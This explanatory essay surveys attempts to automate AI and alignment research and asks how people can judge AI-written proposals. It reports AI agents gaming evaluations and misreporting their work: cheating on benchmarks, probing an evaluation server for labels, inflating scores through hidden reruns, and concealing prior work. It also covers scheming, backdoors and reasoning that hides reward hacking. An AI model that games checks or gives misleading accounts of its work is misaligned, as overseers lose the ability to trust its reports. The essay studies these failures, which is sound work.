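*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used a second neural network to determine what the agent should predict. The agent outputs a probability for each action, along with lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. The second network, the *meta-network*, takes in a stretch of the agent's experience and outputs targets for the probabilities and the numbers, and the agent adjusts itself to match them. The researchers trained many agents this way and repeatedly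 adjusted the meta-network's weights in the direction that raised the agents' scores. They therefore searched over the weights of a network, whereas Chen and colleagues had searched over lines of code.

One version of the rule, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that new agents using it scored 13.86 on those games, better than agents using earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an average over the middle half of results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which is more impressive because the search had not used them. A later version, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and did better still.

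Oh and colleagues then studied what the unlabelled numbers had come to represent. They found that the numbers carry information about large rewards coming soon and about how undecided the agent will be over its next actions. Hand-written rules don't usually train an agent to predict its own indecision, so this may be a new idea that people could use.

The analysis explains some of what the agent learns to predict, but not how the meta-network turns experience into targets, which is the rule itself. The accompanying code, Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL*, supplies Disco103 as a file of trained weights. Anyone can run Disco103, or train a different meta-network from scratch, without knowing why it works. Theorists rearranged Lion's rule and found a limit that no experiment had shown, but nobody can do the same with Disco103's weights.

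Researchers could test the partial explanation by writing a rule by hand that makes agents predict large rewards and their own indecision. If agents using it recovered much of the gain, people would have extracted an idea from the network. If the agents didn't, the features Oh and colleagues could name would probably be the less important ones.

AI can also search for training methods by writing code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find learning rules for games with hidden information, such as poker. One rule changes a standard method in which a player tracks how much better each rejected option would have done. The new version discounts old records at a rate that depends on how much they have fluctuated. People can describe this mechanism in a sentence and remove it to test what it contributes.

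### Methods that agents optimise against a score

Since 2025, language-model agents have also run their own experiments on training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Researchers measure a method's success by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would reach if trained on correct labels. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 79.4% closes 97% of the gap.

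Anthropic reports that the agents reached 97% on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab* adds that on new tasks they reached 94% for mathematics but only 47% for code. Some agents cheated. One guessed the most common answers to mathematics problems, and another probed the evaluation server for the correct labels.

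In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and kept improving it against public benchmarks. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while experienced human researchers closed at most 20%.

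The 28 human researchers had at most eight hours each, so the comparison shows what each side can do with limited resources rather than how talented it is. Stronger evidence for the agents' methods is that they also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from human ideas did not help them. All these figures measure what the methods achieve. Benchmark scores can't show which part of a method reduces deception, which a developer would need to know to predict where the method will stop working.

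AI companies have begun to use such agents in their own training. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol chose the training settings and the processors and ran the training script after a short prompt. Choosing settings for an existing script is a long way from inventing a method. Outsiders can't judge Sol's part in much detail either, because the 81-page document that OpenAI published about the models doesn't mention it, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

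### Matching a human method without having seen it

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced it. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

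By a generous estimate, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and Sol had inflated its score by other means. After accounting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. This result may understate what such a model can do because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

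Both models had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping good results. If repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. The models' transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

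Someone who read only the write-ups would have believed that each model had invented a new mechanism that worked. Both write-ups described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect. They barely mentioned the earlier work they drew on. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, for some of the measurements, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue. The researchers found the problems by checking the submissions against the transcripts and the experiments.

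Rerunning the method with the mechanism removed, and giving both versions the same number of attempts, would have revealed the same problem without any transcript. This is the simplest test of prediction, since a reader who believes the explanation should expect the score to fall when the mechanism is removed.

Newer models did better, but SDPO was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. The evidence was that it had searched the code for the term "SDPO" while working. Someone reading only the write-up would have credited Astra with an invention and missed the human paper that explains the idea. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. It then presented another change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. Even models with prior knowledge of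 SDPO did not match the original paper's results, so implementing an idea was evidently difficult, as well as coming up with one.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on broader research, where no single score defines success. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote each paper grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model no longer resemble its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own use and separate funds for experiments.

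The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The human authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are both clear rejections. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents had dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, even though it had 110 hours left.

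The agent then argued in a paper that the model's inner workings contain no useful signal of a change in the data. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts. A reader who trusted the conclusion would have given up on a line of research that the agent had barely explored.

In this case, a careful reader could have found the error from the paper alone. The agent's own AI reviewer found it, objecting that failure with six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. The agent responded by adding caveats, and gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had reviewed early drafts favorably. It is unclear how good the stricter reviewer was, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well.

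Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' logs and code, and found no sign of hidden or invented results in the final papers. The agents had started with exciting claims and abandoned them when the evidence contradicted them. Epoch AI saw different behavior, perhaps because its task had a score to raise. Agents that report their experiments honestly can still draw bad conclusions from them, and it took people who had spent months on the question to identify which of the many flaws mattered.

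Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them doubt AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the grades were not close, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly the same faults.

Misreported experiments are common in larger samples. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave agents research directions that came from published scientists. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of the 135 resulting papers had integrity defects, and that only three of the nine agents produced any paper without them. *Into the Unknown* also cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of tasks. Such a paper can seem sound, and a reader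 may carefully learn its explanation of a method that doesn't work, so the experiments need checking before the explanation is worth studying.

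## Evidence on judging alignment proposals written by AI

An *alignment proposal* is a suggested method, experiment or argument for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, or for showing that it does. AI companies plan to have AI systems write many of these proposals and do much of the underlying research, while people check the results. AI agents already misreport experiments and jump to conclusions, so the plan depends on how well people check their work.

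*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a plan in which AI agents help people work out how to align a slightly more capable successor. Together they estimate the probability that the successor is not *scheming*, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy the successor, and it helps align the next model. People hand over more of the work each time, until their role is like that of a research funder.

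In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that developers only have to build a system that is better at alignment research than they are, rather than solve alignment once and for all. They would then concentrate on evaluating the system's work, which Leike expected to be a lot easier than producing it.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

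Leike's best evidence comes from academic reviewing. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend three hours each on it. When the conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees made the same decision 77% of the time. Leike thought this rate was very high, given that reviewing a paper takes about a hundredth of the effort of writing it.

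Agreement on 77% of papers is less impressive when compared with chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would agree about 62% of the time. If they disagree on the other 23% of papers, each committee accepts 11 or 12 papers in every hundred that the other rejects, which is nearly half of the papers it accepts. Agreement also doesn't show that a paper is correct. Leike claimed only that judging whether a paper should get into NeurIPS is easier than writing one that does.

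Leike also argued that if alignment research were as hard to judge as to do, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. This applies to human research too, so it is a reason to hope that checking is easier, but not evidence that it is. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about alignment, thought the opposite danger was more likely, because informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people too easily.

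Leike gave some exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. More worryingly, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would find nothing wrong with the training code.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks this kind of ignorance is the main obstacle. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert cannot convince the client that this is impossible. Wentworth points out that an expert with such a client may benefit from delivering something that looks right and hiding its faults.

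Wentworth gives a more formal example from computer science. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. A reviewer could not tell from the code whether it will ever stop, but they can reject it and ask for a program that plainly does. The same policy would work for alignment proposals if some of the good ones are easy to check, but nobody knows whether any are.

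Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, places alignment somewhere between mathematics, where people recognise a good answer far more easily than they find one, and fields where everything rests on complicated judgements and checking is not much easier than producing. He expects fooling a reviewer to be easier than doing good work if the review is short, but harder if the review is long and well-informed critics point out holes. The experiment in which trained models misled readers who had three minutes per question fits his expectation for short reviews, but it did not test long reviews with critics.

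Christiano's strongest example is cryptography, where people find it much easier to recognise an attack on a cipher than to think of one. Dai replied by citing AES, a standard cipher. Dai guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning which attacks to worry about, and they still cannot prove that it is secure. Both points seem right. Once someone has found a flaw, others can confirm it quickly, but a cipher with no known flaws deserves trust only if capable people have looked hard for them. Checking a design can therefore be easier than producing it and still not be reliable enough.

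Leike accepted something similar. He thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal, but was more hopeful about people who have AI systems to help them look for flaws. In an OpenAI study, people found 50% more flaws with a model's critiques than without them. But the task was not hard for people, so the study is weak evidence about work that reviewers can barely follow.

Wentworth also offered a counting argument. Of all the ten-page documents that would convince a reviewer, only a tiny fraction would be correct, so an AI trained to convince reviewers will probably write an incorrect one. Christiano objected that the same count applies to human authors, who do sometimes write good proposals. This objection is strong because the count treats all documents as equally likely, and nobody writes documents at random. Wentworth answered that human authors know how they reached an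 idea and can trust that process as well as the result. An AI might give a convincing account of a process it did not follow.

### What each kind of check leaves unknown

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses the example of a murder suspect called Bob to explain why it matters who wrote a proposal. Bob gives the police a detailed and consistent alibi. They believe it partly because of the detail and partly because they doubt that Bob could invent so much. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be very weak evidence. Reviewers of an AI-written proposal likewise need evidence about the system that wrote it, and they need more of it when they are less able to judge the proposal itself.

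Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can check it. They can check some of it by experiment and some by formal methods such as proof, but they can check the rest only by thinking and arguing.

**Experiments.** In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that language models trained to write insecure code started to misbehave in unrelated ways. Other researchers can check this by repeating the training, changing the code or trying another model. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this kind of work, because researchers have full access to the models and can run experiments at the speed of computers. Even if the finding passes these checks, people still don't know whether it holds for more capable models, or whether the test measured what they care about. Replying to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agrees that someone has to understand the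 goal well enough to notice when one measurement reflects it better than another.

Researchers can also study the gap between tested and untested cases by experiment. For example, they might train a model on easy physics problems, see how it does on harder ones, and use the result to predict its behaviour on problems they cannot mark. But this fails if the model behaves well only because it has worked out that it is being tested.

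Even after software has checked a proof, people have to judge whether the theorem states the property they care about. This is harder in alignment than in number theory because the key terms have no agreed definitions. Theorists have proved that the Lion optimizer limits the size of a network's weights, but nobody knows how to write "this model is honest" as a condition on the weights, which a proof would require.

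**Conceptual work** includes descriptions of how AI might cause a catastrophe, overall strategies, and arguments for approaches that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith counts work as conceptual if there is no better check on it than review by readers, whatever skills it takes to produce. Relativity required a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could test it. When such work survives review, people know only that the readers who examined it found no decisive objection. This is worth something, but philosophers and forecasters disagree for decades, which biologists seldom do. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* gives an example from 2021, when many people could not tell whether Christiano or the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was right about how suddenly AI would advance, though both made reasonable points. An AI system's arguments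 might leave them equally unsure.

A real proposal usually mixes these kinds of work. Suppose an agent proposes a training method for honesty. A score can show that the method works on a benchmark, but someone then has to argue that a model which is honest there will also be honest when it could gain a lot by lying. This argument is conceptual, and so is the argument that combines all the evidence about a model into a judgement that it is safe.

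Carlsmith proposes automating the experiments first and using them to find better ways of judging arguments. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and measure whether AI help lets those readers catch them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can recover the results by working with the model. Both experiments have known answers, so they would measure accuracy rather than persuasion. The main doubt is whether planted mistakes resemble the ones that remain after an AI system has learned to satisfy reviewers.

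### How sound research could add up to a misleading safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce a convincing safety case for a dangerous model even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can safely find out whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance, so researchers rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests and probes of the model's internals.
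2. Deciding what those measures imply is a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*. It has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.
3. Agents that learn from such judgements will make mistakes that reviewers miss, and these will be harder to spot than human researchers' mistakes.
4. Different results will share assumptions, so even if each paper is correct, people may be far too confident in the whole collection.
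5. Developers might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous model.

The first step seems right for the most capable models. The second combines two claims that are not equally well supported. Plenty of evidence shows that experts disagree about research findings. But disagreement can come from random error, which shrinks when many people judge the same thing, while a shared bias does not. As an example of shared bias, Bowkis and colleagues cite the widespread belief among nineteenth-century physicists in a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. The example is fair, but experiments helped end that belief, so it supports Carlsmith's view that work people can test is much safer to automate than work they cannot.

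For the third step, the main reason is *optimisation pressure*. If reviewers catch nine out of ten coding errors but only one in ten unjustified generalisations, training an agent on their verdicts will teach it to avoid coding errors but hardly discourage it from generalising too far. A larger share of its remaining mistakes will then be ones reviewers miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed this happening with small models in their experiments on misleading answers. Current models also cheat openly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can currently catch many of these errors fairly easily, but they are concerned about harder tasks, where nobody has a reliable answer to train on.

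They also expect mistakes that no human would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Once reviewers know about this mistake, a simple program can check for it. A model might also recognise an AI-written test from subtle features of its style, which a human reviewer would not think to check. But if people and AI reviewers have different blind spots, each may catch what the other misses, as long as neither has seen the other's verdict.

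Some arguments may be beyond human readers. The Riemann proof shows that people can have good grounds to rely on such an argument, but only because software could check every step. No software can check whether a set of honesty tests justifies the conclusion that a model is safe.

In the fourth step, the most original part of the paper, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate the effect of this shared assumption, suppose reviewers begin with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely from an honest model as from a schemer. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of scheming of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong,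 and that if it is, a schemer would produce the same results as an honest model. The probability of scheming is then about 9%. A hundred more papers based on the theory would barely reduce that probability, but one good test of the theory might reduce it substantially.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but agents that are copies of one model also share the same training, and they can write far more papers than anyone could examine for hidden connections between them. Using models from several companies would help a little, although these learn from much of the same text. Asking an agent to choose a few key papers would make the connections easier to trace, but people would have to trust its choice. Engineers already draw diagrams of how the pieces of evidence in a safety case depend on each other, but these help only with dependencies that someone has noticed.

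Critics have most room to disagree with the last step. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve safeguards "incrementally with our models". Companies release many models, each only somewhat more capable than the last, and learn from what goes wrong. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to see. The disagreement is therefore about whether serious failures will first appear in a mild form. They probably would in a model that behaves badly out of habit, but would not in one that schemes only when it expects to succeed.

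The paper shows how the plan could fail but doesn't estimate how often it would. Its authors propose an experiment that could provide an estimate. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with help from other agents.

### Whether experts agree about proposals

Before anyone checks a result, somebody has to decide which proposals to pursue. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models make these choices as experienced safety researchers do. They built the test in four stages:

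1. They collected 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme for four-month projects. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested questions that could have motivated each one.
2. They settled on 45 questions, some of which they wrote themselves, and used Opus 4.6 to generate and select 135 new proposals, three for each question.
3. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of the ten scored each question's proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
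4. They looked for pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both judgements after the discussion. They allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166.

This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. The right answer for each pair is whichever proposal that one confident researcher preferred.

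Baig and colleagues estimated how well another expert would do by using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the answer. For each proposal in a pair, they drew one of these scores at random, then compared the two scores to get a preference. This preference matched the answer in 77% of 85 pairs. In 50 of those pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, which allows a more direct comparison, and agreement was 83%.

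Neither figure describes how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general. When researchers working alone judged proposals for the same question, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues deliberately kept clear cases, because a test needs answers that people can defend. But they justified their filters partly by showing that the filters raised agreement in the same data, so the 77% estimate may be somewhat high.

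The low initial agreement is a bad sign for any plan in which one person picks the best of an agent's proposals, but it may be less serious than it looks. All the proposals came from one model, which had already discarded its weaker ideas, so the rest may have been about equally good. If so, it matters little which one a reviewer prefers.

Recordings of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time and care could fix both problems. In another 23% they disagreed about factual predictions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, and experiments could eventually settle many of these disagreements. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment can settle.

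The AI models scored from about 41% to 60%. Claude Fable 5 did best, and Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model from chance. Fable 5's score is weak evidence of ability by itself, because if all 19 tested models had guessed at random on the 92 pairs, the best would typically have scored about 60% too. Two other results are better evidence that Fable 5 has some ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and it chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

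Those figures imply that Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. In each of these pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that the models often did. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of the two proposals could also change the models' estimates by up to 25 points.

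Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped only some of them. According to Baig and colleagues, models given examples often looked for techniques that a particular researcher liked. A model could raise its score this way without getting better at judging research.

Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so TASTE measures agreement among experts, not whether a proposal works. If all ten researchers shared a mistaken belief about which techniques are promising, a model whose answers reflected that belief could get a perfect score, while more accurate answers would lose points. To measure judgement directly, researchers would have to carry out some of both the rejected and the preferred projects and compare the results. Having people do this would be expensive, but agents that can run experiments cheaply might make it practical.

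### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A single result can show how much a reviewer gains by understanding why a method works. Developers try to stop models from *reward hacking*, which means taking a shortcut to a good score without doing the task as intended. In October 2026 a safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

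| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose an agent had proposed this penalty as an alignment method and reported only the first row. A reviewer would see that the model discussed shortcuts less than half as often as before, and that the result was reproducible. The reviewer would naturally conclude that the penalty discourages shortcuts, and might then recommend it for larger models and keep reading their reasoning to check that they behave.

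Training makes a model less likely to do whatever led to a penalty. If the penalty depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid it by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Giving up a shortcut loses the score it would have earned, so the model does better by keeping the shortcut and not mentioning it. The penalized terms should therefore become rarer while the shortcuts continue, with a growing share of them unmentioned.

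If the features in the second row are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The large drop in related terms must therefore be mostly a change in how the model wrote.

The mechanism also predicts that the terms should not become rarer if the penalty cannot depend on the reasoning. In a similar run at Google, whatever applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. The two runs were small and may differ in other ways, but the prediction could easily have failed. Baker and colleagues had already reported in 2025, in a study that Carlsmith cites, that penalising bad intentions in a model's reasoning hides reward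 hacking without removing it. A reviewer who knew that study could have questioned the penalty before anyone used it.

If the reviewer had understood the mechanism, they would have known to ask for a measure of shortcuts that does not depend on what the model writes about them, such as the features of its solutions. They still could not have predicted how large the effects would be, or that shortcuts would increase by about a quarter. The obvious variant of the method is to penalise those features instead. By the same reasoning, this would discourage the shortcuts people know how to recognise, but the model might learn others that lack those features.
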